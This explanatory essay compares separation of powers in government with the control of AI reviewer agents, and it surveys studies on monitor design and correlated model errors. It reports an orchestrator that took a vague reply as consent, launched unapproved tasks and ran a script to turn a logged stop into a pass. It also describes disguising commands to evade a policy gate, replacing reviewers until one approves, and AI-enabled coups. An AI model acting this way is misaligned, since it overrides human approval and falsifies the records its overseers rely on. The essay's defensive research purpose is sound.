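|---|---|---|
| Which model does the review | Appointment | Fidesz electing constitutional judges with its own votes |
| The wording of the reviewer's instructions | Instruction | Poland's 2015 law on how its Constitutional Tribunal had to decide cases |
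| Which tools and how much computing time it gets | Pay | Gujarat's factories paying auditors less than a proper audit cost |
| Which files and messages it sees | Instruction | Officials allegedly obstructing the Education Department's acting inspector general |
| Whether its verdict binds | Instruction, to those who would carry out the verdict | Szydło refusing to publish the Tribunal's rulings |
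| When it stops, and whether another replaces it | Removal at will, then a new appointment | Trump dismissing 17 inspectors general |

Few governments hold all six powers over the same checker. A developer can withhold some of them from an orchestrator. In the research system *ArcticSwarm* (2026), for example, the harness rather than the orchestrator launches a reviewer for each question.

Pay is the weakest part of the analogy, because a sub-agent has no livelihood. Its tools and computing time affect what it can find out, as an auditor's fee does, but they give it no personal reason to please anyone. In the model d > p × V, a reviewer that runs for one task has no post worth keeping, so V is probably close to zero and dependence has little effect.

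The selection effect is stronger here because a president has to guess how a nominee will rule, while an orchestrator can write priorities into the reviewer's instructions. If the orchestrator tells the reviewer to report only errors that stop the program from running, the reviewer will pass insecure code while following its instructions.

### An audit of one workflow

In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) examined how an orchestrator used these powers over several weeks. They audited nine pieces of their own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, including a Fortran program, two book revisions and the paper itself. A person had to approve each stage. A reviewing sub-agent compared each document with a fixed list of defects, and after each group of tasks the orchestrator checked for changes outside the plan. Nearly all these controls were written instructions to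 the same model they constrained.

The orchestrator was supposed to send the reviewer only a document's location and its stage in the process. In 39 of the 81 recorded prompts, it added text of its own, such as summaries of earlier findings and claims that it had fixed them.

In one project, the orchestrator asked the users whether to replace a chapter's figures, took their vague reply as consent, and added four tasks to a plan they had already approved. The reviewer reported, as a serious finding, that nobody had approved the new tasks, but it had no power to stop the work. The orchestrator edited the tasks and launched them within two minutes, without getting another review or asking the users, who later ordered it to restore the figures.

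After the orchestrator restored the figures, its file check recorded a stop. Seconds later, the orchestrator ran a script to change the entry to a pass. The stop stayed in the log only because the script changed the wrong line.

Other results make it doubtful that the orchestrator was looking for easy approval. The reviewer returned a clean report in only five of 111 reviews, and its first review found a blocking defect in 15 of 20 documents. The orchestrator also asked for more reviews than the rules required. Of 51 repeat reviews in three projects, 30 followed a report with no blocking defect, and six of those 30 found a blocking defect in the revised document.

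Abdo and Brom designed the workflow and were its only users. They had no comparison group, and Claude Code did the analysis under their direction. Their study can show that an orchestrator sometimes ignores its checker, but not how often other orchestrators do.

### Counting who has to take part

A reviewer can stop an agent only if the agent can't go ahead without it. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) measured this for three coding agents in *AuthorityLens*, citing Madison's warning against concentrating powers in one department. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder or reading a file of credentials. For each, they looked for the smallest group of participants (the user, the agent doing the work or a reviewing agent) that could bring it about.

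They then calculated, for each configuration of the software, the number of achievable outcomes and the average number of participants those outcomes required. An average of 1 means that no outcome needs a second participant. The table gives the main results for OpenAI's Codex, the open-source OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI.

| Configuration | Outcomes possible, of 599 | Average participants required |
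|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask or Auto | 597 | 1.47 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan | 537 | 1.00 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 1.86 |
| Gemini CLI, Default with Model Review | 552 | 2.84 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 1.01 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo with Model Review | 552 | 1.99 |

Codex's Full Access mode added only two outcomes to those the agent could already produce. Its main effect was to let the agent produce 279 outcomes alone that need the user's approval in Ask mode and a reviewing model's approval in Auto mode.

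OpenCode's Plan mode stops the main agent from editing files directly. But the agent can still use the command line and delegate work to other agents, so without the user's involvement it can bring about the same 537 outcomes as in Build mode. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the command line, which leaves only 76 possible outcomes.

In Gemini CLI, 473 of the 552 outcomes required the user's confirmation in Default mode, and seven did in Yolo mode. In both modes, Model Review added a reviewing model to all but 11 of the outcomes but made none of them impossible.

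### Why another agent may add no check

Chen and colleagues also scored each participant. For every outcome, a participant gets 1 if it can act alone, 1/2 if it needs one other, 1/3 if it needs two and 0 if it cannot contribute. Its score is the average over all 599 outcomes. In Codex's Ask mode, the main agent can bring about 318 outcomes alone and 279 with the user, so it scores (318 + 279/2)/599, or about 0.76.

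If that agent launches another, the new agent inherits its permissions and also scores 0.76, while the first agent's score stays the same. Chen and colleagues call this replicating authority, because two agents can now do the same things independently. In OpenCode, even the sub-agent for exploring code scores 0.90, the same as the main agent.

Adding an agent separates authority only if that agent's agreement is required. In Gemini CLI's Yolo mode, for example, Model Review lowers the main agent's score from 0.92 to 0.47 and gives the reviewer 0.45.

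A reviewer that an orchestrator chooses to launch adds no separation, because the orchestrator could have finished the work without it. Similarly, a president gives up some power when he needs the Senate's consent, but none when he asks for an adviser's opinion, even if the advice improves his decision. A reviewer can also be required for some outcomes and able to bring about others alone. In Codex's Auto mode, the reviewing model must approve 279 outcomes and can bring about another 134 by itself.

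These scores measure what could happen in fixed versions of the software, not how often it happens, and they weight all 599 outcomes equally. They also count every reviewer as one participant, no matter how careless it is or how closely it resembles the agent it reviews.

### Errors that models share

In the surviving transcripts of the workflow that Abdo and Brom audited, the same model, Claude Opus 5, produced almost every response by the orchestrator, the workers and the reviewer.

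*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as models improve.

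Newer studies mostly point the same way:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84% right, against 91% for the best single model.
- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.
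- In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of financial markets, two strong models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from one company.
- In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. The usual formula for n correlated forecasters, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), gives the same result when their errors correlate at r = 0.68.

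The evidence on reviewing is more mixed than the evidence on exams and forecasts. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 30 pieces of code and text with 150 planted errors, all apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by fresh copies of that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by a fresh copy and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But that pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper model from another company did no better than the model that wrote the work. Song worked alone, and the records of the same-model reviews include no raw output that others could check.

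### Models that favour their own output

A reviewer may also be too generous to work that resembles its own. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers and found that, even after controlling for accuracy, judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. A Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although the Qwen model had scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51%. A reviewer from the same model family as the worker is therefore a weak safeguard against this bias.

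Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested six small models on medical images. The models accepted 71% of wrong answers on average. A model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if it had produced the answer itself, even though it judged in a fresh context and did not know who had written the answer. These results may not carry over to larger models or other kinds of work.

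The strongest models may be less biased. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), all four judges favoured their own model family, GPT-5 the least. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 did not favour its own output overall, though it overrated itself on whether it had used tools in the right order. Launching a new agent to do the checking also helps somewhat, since *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rate an action as safer when the conversation presents it as their own.

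### What a shared blind spot costs

Suppose a worker makes an error in 10% of cases, and its reviewer misses 20% of errors. If the reviewer is independent of the worker, errors get through in 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of cases.

Now suppose the reviewer would make 60% of the worker's errors itself, and so can't recognise them. Errors then get through in at least 0.10 × 0.60, or 6%, of cases. If the reviewer also misses 20% of the errors it does not share, the total is 6.8%. The 60% is an assumption for this example. Kim and colleagues also report 60%, but they measured how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often a reviewer misses a worker's mistake.

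*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) gives the general rule. Let b(x) be the chance that the worker makes an error on task x, and t(x) the chance that the reviewer then misses it. The share of tasks on which an error gets through is the average of b(x) × t(x) over all tasks. Multiplying the two separate averages gives the same answer only if the reviewer is no more likely to miss errors on the tasks where the worker makes them most often. A developer can check this condition by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the worker's own errors by its miss rate on independently planted errors. In the example, the ratio is 0.68/0.20, or 3.4.

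Adding more reviewers of the same kind hardly helps. The table shows how many cases still contain an error after every reviewer approves them, assuming all the reviewers share a blind spot.

| Reviewers who must all approve | Independent reviewers | Reviewers who share 60% of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 6.8% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 6.2% |
| 3 | 0.08% | 6.0% |

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) proves that when reviewers share a blind spot, adding more of them cannot raise reliability above a certain limit. Even if no error gets past every reviewer, each extra reviewer improves reliability less than the one before, because the remaining errors are the hardest to catch. In one of Han's calculations, half the answers are wrong, a reviewer accepts 30% of the wrong ones, and verdicts on the same wrong answer correlate at 0.3. After five approvals, 4.7% of the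 accepted answers are wrong, about 20 times as many as there would be if the verdicts were independent. Han tested the theory only on simulated data.

### Replacing the reviewer until one approves

An orchestrator can also use its power to replace reviewers to get bad work approved, even if no reviewer is biased or afraid. Suppose each fresh reviewer rejects the bad work with probability 0.8. If the first verdict is final, the work gets through 20% of the time. If the orchestrator may discard a rejection and launch another reviewer, the chance that at least one of five approves is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. With ten reviewers it is 89%.

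A president can also try again after the Senate rejects a nominee, but the rejection is public and takes time. A discarded reviewer may leave only a log entry, and in the workflow that Abdo and Brom studied, the orchestrator wrote the log.

The 67% figure depends on the reviewers judging independently, and copies of one model with the same instructions probably don't. If they always agreed, the chance would stay at 20% however many times they were replaced. If their verdicts correlate at 0.3, one of the distributions that Han uses gives about 48%. Similarity between reviewers therefore makes replacement less effective, just as it weakens a series of reviewers who must all approve. An orchestrator can reduce this similarity by changing the model or rewriting the instructions between attempts.

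A second review is often legitimate, because the worker may have corrected what the first reviewer found. The calculation applies to work that has not changed. It shows what the power to replace reviewers allows, but Abdo and Brom don't report an orchestrator using it this way. Some agents can modify their own code, and researchers have caught a few of them altering how they were evaluated.

### AI in government posts

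These powers would matter far more if AI systems held public office. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and civil servants, who may refuse. A leader who can replace those people with AI systems loyal to him personally no longer needs their cooperation. The paper also considers AI systems with secret loyalties, which can serve one person while appearing to serve the public.

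In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025) makes a related argument about the American presidency. Whatever legal control unitary executive theory gives the president, one person can't supervise more than two million civilian employees. AI could remove much of that practical limit by applying the president's preferences throughout the government.

Whoever configures an AI official directly sets its d, the term used above for judges. Nixon had to ask three people before one would dismiss Cox. If the same model with the same instructions had held all three posts, it would probably have given the same answer each time. A president's staff could also test an AI system on thousands of invented disputes before giving it a post. The number of seats would no longer matter, because a single change to the shared instructions could change every vote at once, and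 staggered terms would not slow it.

Both works are mainly forecasts and face good objections. Supporters of *Slaughter* could answer that voters are entitled to officials who reliably carry out an elected president's policy. That is a reasonable defence of AI systems that process benefit claims, but it doesn't cover an inspector general or a prosecutor, whose work may require acting against the president.

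AI developers also train their models to refuse some unlawful requests, so a leader could not fully control an AI through instructions alone. This helps only as long as he can't change the training or find a more compliant developer. Governments may also keep a person in each post to sign the AI's decisions, but this will be a weak check if that person approves nearly everything. Chen and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that people accept most permission requests from coding agents.

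Written instructions may make some abuses easier to prove. A leader who wants an AI inspector to ignore a contract may have to tell it so in text, whereas a loyal human inspector might not need to be told. But the text is useful as evidence only if someone the leader cannot dismiss can read it.

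## Keeping the choice of checker away from the agent being checked

An orchestrator controls its reviewer only because the surrounding software allows it, and developers can build that software differently, as several designs published in 2026 do. These designs can be compared by who installs the checker, who can change it while the agents are working, who can remove it, and whether anyone has tested the design.

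### A gate outside the agent's reach

Separation of duties is an old accounting rule under which nobody may both request and approve a sensitive payment. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies the rule to an agent that runs commands on a computer. A planner drafts actions, a policy gate allows or refuses them, an executor carries out the approved ones, and an auditor reviews the record on a schedule. The gate is an ordinary program with 17 rules, not a language model. The agent cannot write to the files that hold the gate, its rules or the record, so it cannot alter or replace the gate.

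Jing tested the system on 313 cases. In 117 of them, the agent disguised a forbidden command to try to get it past the gate, for example by writing a file path in an unusual way. With no gate, 98.3% of the disguised commands succeeded. A gate that checked only the text of each command cut this to 43.6%, and the full set of roles cut it to 30.8%. Adding the operating system's sandbox, which stops programs from changing files outside a permitted folder, cut it to 7.7%. Jing acknowledges that much of the protection came from the sandbox and not from the division of roles.

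The 7.7% comes from a model of how the sandbox behaves. Jing also ran 94 of the commands for real. Of the 66 that tested the sandbox, five (7.6%) had an effect, but the model had predicted none of them. One deleted a file on another disk volume, which the sandbox should have prevented. The system also refused six of 54 harmless tasks, mainly because the gate allowed work in folders that the sandbox did not.

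Jing compared the gate with three language models instructed in writing to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. Claude Opus 5 let through 53 of 59 disguised commands, and GPT-6 Astra let through all 59. These figures count a request for confirmation as permission, assuming the agent would approve its own request. They therefore overstate how many commands the models would have let through with a person watching, but they suit an agent that approves its own requests.

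The tests exposed four faults that design review had missed. In one, the gate checked the description of an action but not the file that would run, so an agent could get approval and then run a different file. This is like a president getting the Senate's consent for one nominee and swearing in another. An approval now covers only the exact contents of the file and works once.

Jing assumes that the agent cannot alter the gate, which also depends on the sandbox. When Jing first switched the sandbox off for comparison, two test commands reached the live system and deleted a protected file.

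### Grants that narrow on the way down

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon software for running agents, with checks that cover whole families of them. The software gives each agent a grant, a list of what it may do, such as which folders it may change and which websites it may reach. A person writes the first grant. An agent can launch others and issue grants to them, but a child's grant at launch cannot exceed its parent's, and no agent can issue a grant to itself.

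*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) applies the same principle by limiting an agent to powers that everyone above it in the chain also has. Tallam tested the core of the software that applies this rule, which decides each case in a few microseconds, but has not tested the full system with working agents.

Eisenach and colleagues wrote L3M in Lean, a programming language whose compiler also checks mathematical proofs. They proved that the limits on grants hold for any record the agents can write. The proofs cover individual checks, and the researchers argue, but do not prove, that the checks together make the system safe. Their argument does not cover the permission to run any command without a sandbox. An agent with that permission could edit its own grant, and only the review of that command could stop it.

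L3M also reserves some changes for people. An agent may edit its own copy of the standing instructions for its role, but only a person can publish them for other agents to use. A person must also approve any build script that an agent writes, and any later edit to the script cancels the approval.

A parent agent can set an alarm on a child agent that the child cannot cancel or alter, for instance one that wakes the child whenever the main copy of the code changes. This protects the check from the agent being checked, although the child can still ignore the alarm when it goes off.

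Narrower grants limit what a child can do, but they don't make it an independent reviewer of its parent, because the parent still sets its grant and budget and can end it. L3M's built-in reviewer avoids this problem because the system calls it, not the worker. Whenever a worker proposes an action that the system can neither undo nor limit in advance, the system sends the proposal to a reviewing model that has no tools. By default, the worker cannot skip this step, though a person can switch it off.

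### Agents choose the work and people set the rules

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) considers agents that belong to different owners and trade with one another, so no single company can give orders to all of them. The agents propose tasks and vote on them. Software turns the results into smart contracts, which are publicly readable programs that run automatically on a blockchain. People set the quorums, the rules for updating an agent's reputation, and the thresholds for freezing an agent.

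Ruan and Zhang describe this as letting agents decide the work but not "the rules under which they are evaluated". The separation is incomplete, because the agents also set each task's quality threshold, which determines how good the work must be to pass.

Four clerk agents, installed at the start, register members, run debates, supply evidence and translate decisions into contracts. They cannot vote, and a human panel oversees them, but the clerk that briefs voters before a debate could still influence many decisions. Ruan and Zhang treat the clerks as trustworthy and leave the possibility of a compromised clerk for later work.

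*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), an earlier working paper, also separates making rules, doing the work and judging it. Each result must pass an independent check before it is released. Ruan illustrates the design with an international payment but does not run the system.

Ruan and Zhang have planned experiments with up to 1,000 agents and published which outcomes would count against them, but they report no results yet. The experiments will replace the human panel with a program that follows fixed rules, so they cannot show how consistently real people would judge.

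*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) describes agents that work inside a company's computer systems. One layer proposes an action, another decides whether the rules allow it, and a third issues the permission. People sign the rules, which are kept in a policy store that agents cannot write to. Goujon argues that under this design only the deciding layer can widen what the agents may do, provided the information reaching that layer is sound. He labels this a reasoned claim and reports no measurements.

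| Design | Who installs the checker | Who can change it during the work | Who can remove it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jing: policy gate | The system's operator | The operator | The operator | Attack tests, partly on a model of the sandbox |
| Eisenach and colleagues: reviewing model | The system, from models a person has listed | A person | A person, by switching review off | Proofs of single checks, and tests of cost |
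| Ruan and Zhang: clerks | The founders | People, through the panel | The panel | No results yet |
| Goujon: deciding layer | People who sign the rules | The same people | The same people | Argument only |

All four keep these decisions with people. But nobody has compared a checker the worker picked with an identical one somebody else picked. Gujarat's experiment with randomly assigned auditors comes closer to that test, but it also changed the auditors' pay.

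### What the worker can still influence

L3M's reviewer receives the proposed action and the worker's stated reason for it. If the reviewer objects, the worker can resubmit the action with a written defence. The reviewer approved about two thirds of actions on first review. When it objected and the worker resubmitted, it approved about nine in ten on the second review.

The reviewer may have been too cautious at first, or the worker may have persuaded it to change its decision. Eisenach and colleagues used ordinary computing tasks and did not measure how often the reviewer caught harmful actions, so we cannot tell from their figures which happened. They warn that a worker's reason may leave out where a value came from or what private data a request carries.

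A developer could reduce this dependence by giving the reviewer evidence that was not written by the worker. L3M already logs each agent's messages and tool calls, and only the system can write to that log. Jing's gate is a partial fix, since it now checks the file that will run and ignores the agent's description of it.

Agents can also approve one another's requests. According to an industry analysis quoted in Jing, separation of duties works because a person cannot approve her own request, but agents "can, by routing through each other." If two workers review each other's actions, one planted instruction that reaches both can get anything approved. Jing did not test this kind of collusion. L3M's reviewer is less exposed because it has no tools, so it makes no requests that a worker could approve in return.

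A checker that the worker did not choose can still make the same mistakes as the worker. In the L3M tests, Claude Opus 5 did the work and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed it. If nobody lists a smaller model, L3M uses the worker's own model as the reviewer. Picking one model family for every role creates the same shared blind spots whether a person or an orchestrator does it. Ruan and Zhang add that a dishonest or hacked model provider could corrupt all the agents on its models at once, and recommend using several providers.

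Jing's gate shares no blind spots with a language model, but its rules cover only what their author thought of. Jing expects a language model could help with cases that depend on context, but the fixed rules would override it wherever they apply. That combination is also untested.

### Cost and delay

Eisenach and colleagues ran L3M on 37 tasks, three times each. Reviewing the worker's commands increased model calls by roughly 85% and tokens, the units of text that models process, by roughly 50%. A typical reviewed call took 8.6 seconds longer. The success rate barely changed, from 41.7% without review to 40.5% or 43.2% with it. When they limited the agent to tools that need no review, its success rate fell to 27.0%.

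About 2.4% of the reviewed calls ended in a disagreement that a person would have to settle. One person can probably handle 24 such decisions per thousand calls carefully. But someone who supervises 50 busy agents may start approving everything, which would make this last check ineffective.

Jing's gate uses fixed rules and makes no model calls, so it takes less compute to run. But when eight processes wrote to its record at once, the record lost 31% of the entries until Jing added a lock. An auditor reading that record would have seen no sign that entries were missing.

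### How far the comparison with government holds

A reviewing agent that exists for one task probably has no career to lose, so it needs neither tenure nor secure pay. Its place in the process does need protection, because Chen and colleagues found that a reviewer is a check only if the worker cannot finish without it. The worker must also be unable to write the reviewer's instructions or decide what the reviewer sees.

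The government benefited from vacancies at the Merit Systems Protection Board, but developers can also design systems so that a worker gains nothing by disabling its checker. Jing's system treats an unanswered request as a refusal, and L3M treats an unreachable reviewer as one that has objected. This default has to work even when something breaks, but when Jing deliberately corrupted the rules or damaged other parts, the system failed to stop in one of eight cases.

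An AI checker is easier to reinstate than a judge, because a person can start an identical copy the next day and no successor has a fair claim to the seat. It is harder to undo what the agent did in the meantime. L3M can restore files that an agent changed, but it cannot recall data that has left the computer.

A developer can also run a candidate checker through thousands of test cases before using it, which no senate can do with a judge, and can then make enough copies to avoid a backlog. But every copy has the same faults, so one bad rule affects every case, while one bad judge on a court of 15 has only one vote.

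That is a strong reason to keep AI checkers removable by people. Another of Jing's four faults made the gate refuse two kinds of action every time, which looked like strictness, but that part of the gate had stopped working. Tenure keeps some bad judges in office, and constitutions accept this to protect the good ones from the government. People can avoid most of this problem with an AI checker by protecting it only from the worker.

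### Removal power above both agents

In the American dispute over removal power, Chief Justice Roberts argued that the president's power to remove officials keeps them accountable to voters, while Justice Sutherland argued that officials who depend on the president for their jobs can't be relied on to act independently of him. Both can be right, and their arguments conflict only when the person with the removal power is also the one being checked.

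A developer can let a human dismiss both the worker agent and the agent that checks it, and let the worker dismiss neither. This answers Roberts's argument, because the human is responsible for both agents and can replace either if it does badly. The checker also doesn't depend on the worker to keep its place, which was Sutherland's concern.

The model d > p × V gives the same result even for a future checker that did value its post. The worker cannot have the checker dismissed for objecting to its plan, so p is zero as far as the worker is concerned. If the checker ignores the human's instructions, p is high, so the checker depends on the human and not on the worker, as intended.

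The same arrangement already exists where a government regulates companies. A president can now dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, but Amazon cannot, so the commission can still act against Amazon, at least while the president has no interest of his own in the case. Inspectors general lack this protection, because the president who can dismiss them also runs the departments they inspect.

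This works only if the human uses the power herself. If she is busy and lets the worker draft the reviewer's instructions, the worker regains the most useful part of the appointment power. The same happens if she replaces the reviewer each time the worker complains about it. The system should require an explicit decision from her, since Abdo and Brom's orchestrator treated a vague reply as consent. It could also block rejected work from going to a second reviewer unless the work has changed or the human agrees, and record every reviewer replacement in a log the worker cannot edit.

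The checker's powers should be narrow. It needs to be able to stop an action and explain why, but not to carry out actions itself. If it could, somebody would have to check those actions too.

### When the human is the one who needs checking

This arrangement assumes that the human wants an honest checker. If she is using the agents to defraud customers or spy on opponents, she can dismiss a checker that objects, or write its instructions so that it never will. The worker's inability to dismiss the checker then protects nobody, because both agents serve the same person. L3M has this limit, since it lets a person give one agent both private data and unrestricted internet access. Eisenach and colleagues accept that it can enforce a person's choices but cannot ensure that they are good.

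The same limit applies to the design of the rules. Jing's division of roles comes partly from imperial China, where one department drafted policy, another reviewed it and a third carried it out. The emperor could dismiss the head of each department, so the departments could check one another's work much better than they could check him.

One response is to divide the human's power among several people. In AgentCity, the panel that can freeze agents and amend the basic rules has at least five members, and Ruan and Zhang recommend seven. Members may not judge agents they have a financial link to. Nobody may be the sole approver of more than two similar decisions in a row. Two thirds of the panel can vote to take a misbehaving member's deposit.

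On a seven-member panel, that vote takes five members, so three can block it. Ruan and Zhang calculate that bribing two thirds of the panel would cost at least 67% of the value of the work at stake. By the same formula, bribing the three members needed to protect a corrupt colleague would cost 3/7 of that value, or about 43%. They concede that the design has no defence if the panel is corrupt and most of the agents are hostile.

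Somebody also has to choose the panel, and somebody has to watch whoever does. Adding another level helps only if its members answer to different people from the level below. Constitutions avoid an endless chain of checkers by arranging the powers in a loop. Voters choose the president and the legislature, those two choose the judges, and the judges can rule against both and protect the next election. The loop has no final checker, and it fails when one party controls enough of it at once, as happened in Venezuela.

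A company or agency that runs AI agents can adopt part of this by giving an outsider, such as a regulator or a court, access to the record of what the agents did and of every change to their checkers. The outsider could not stop a harmful action but could expose it afterwards, provided the human in charge cannot alter the record or dismiss the person who reads it. That person would have a career to lose, and so would need secure tenure, which the AI checker does not need.
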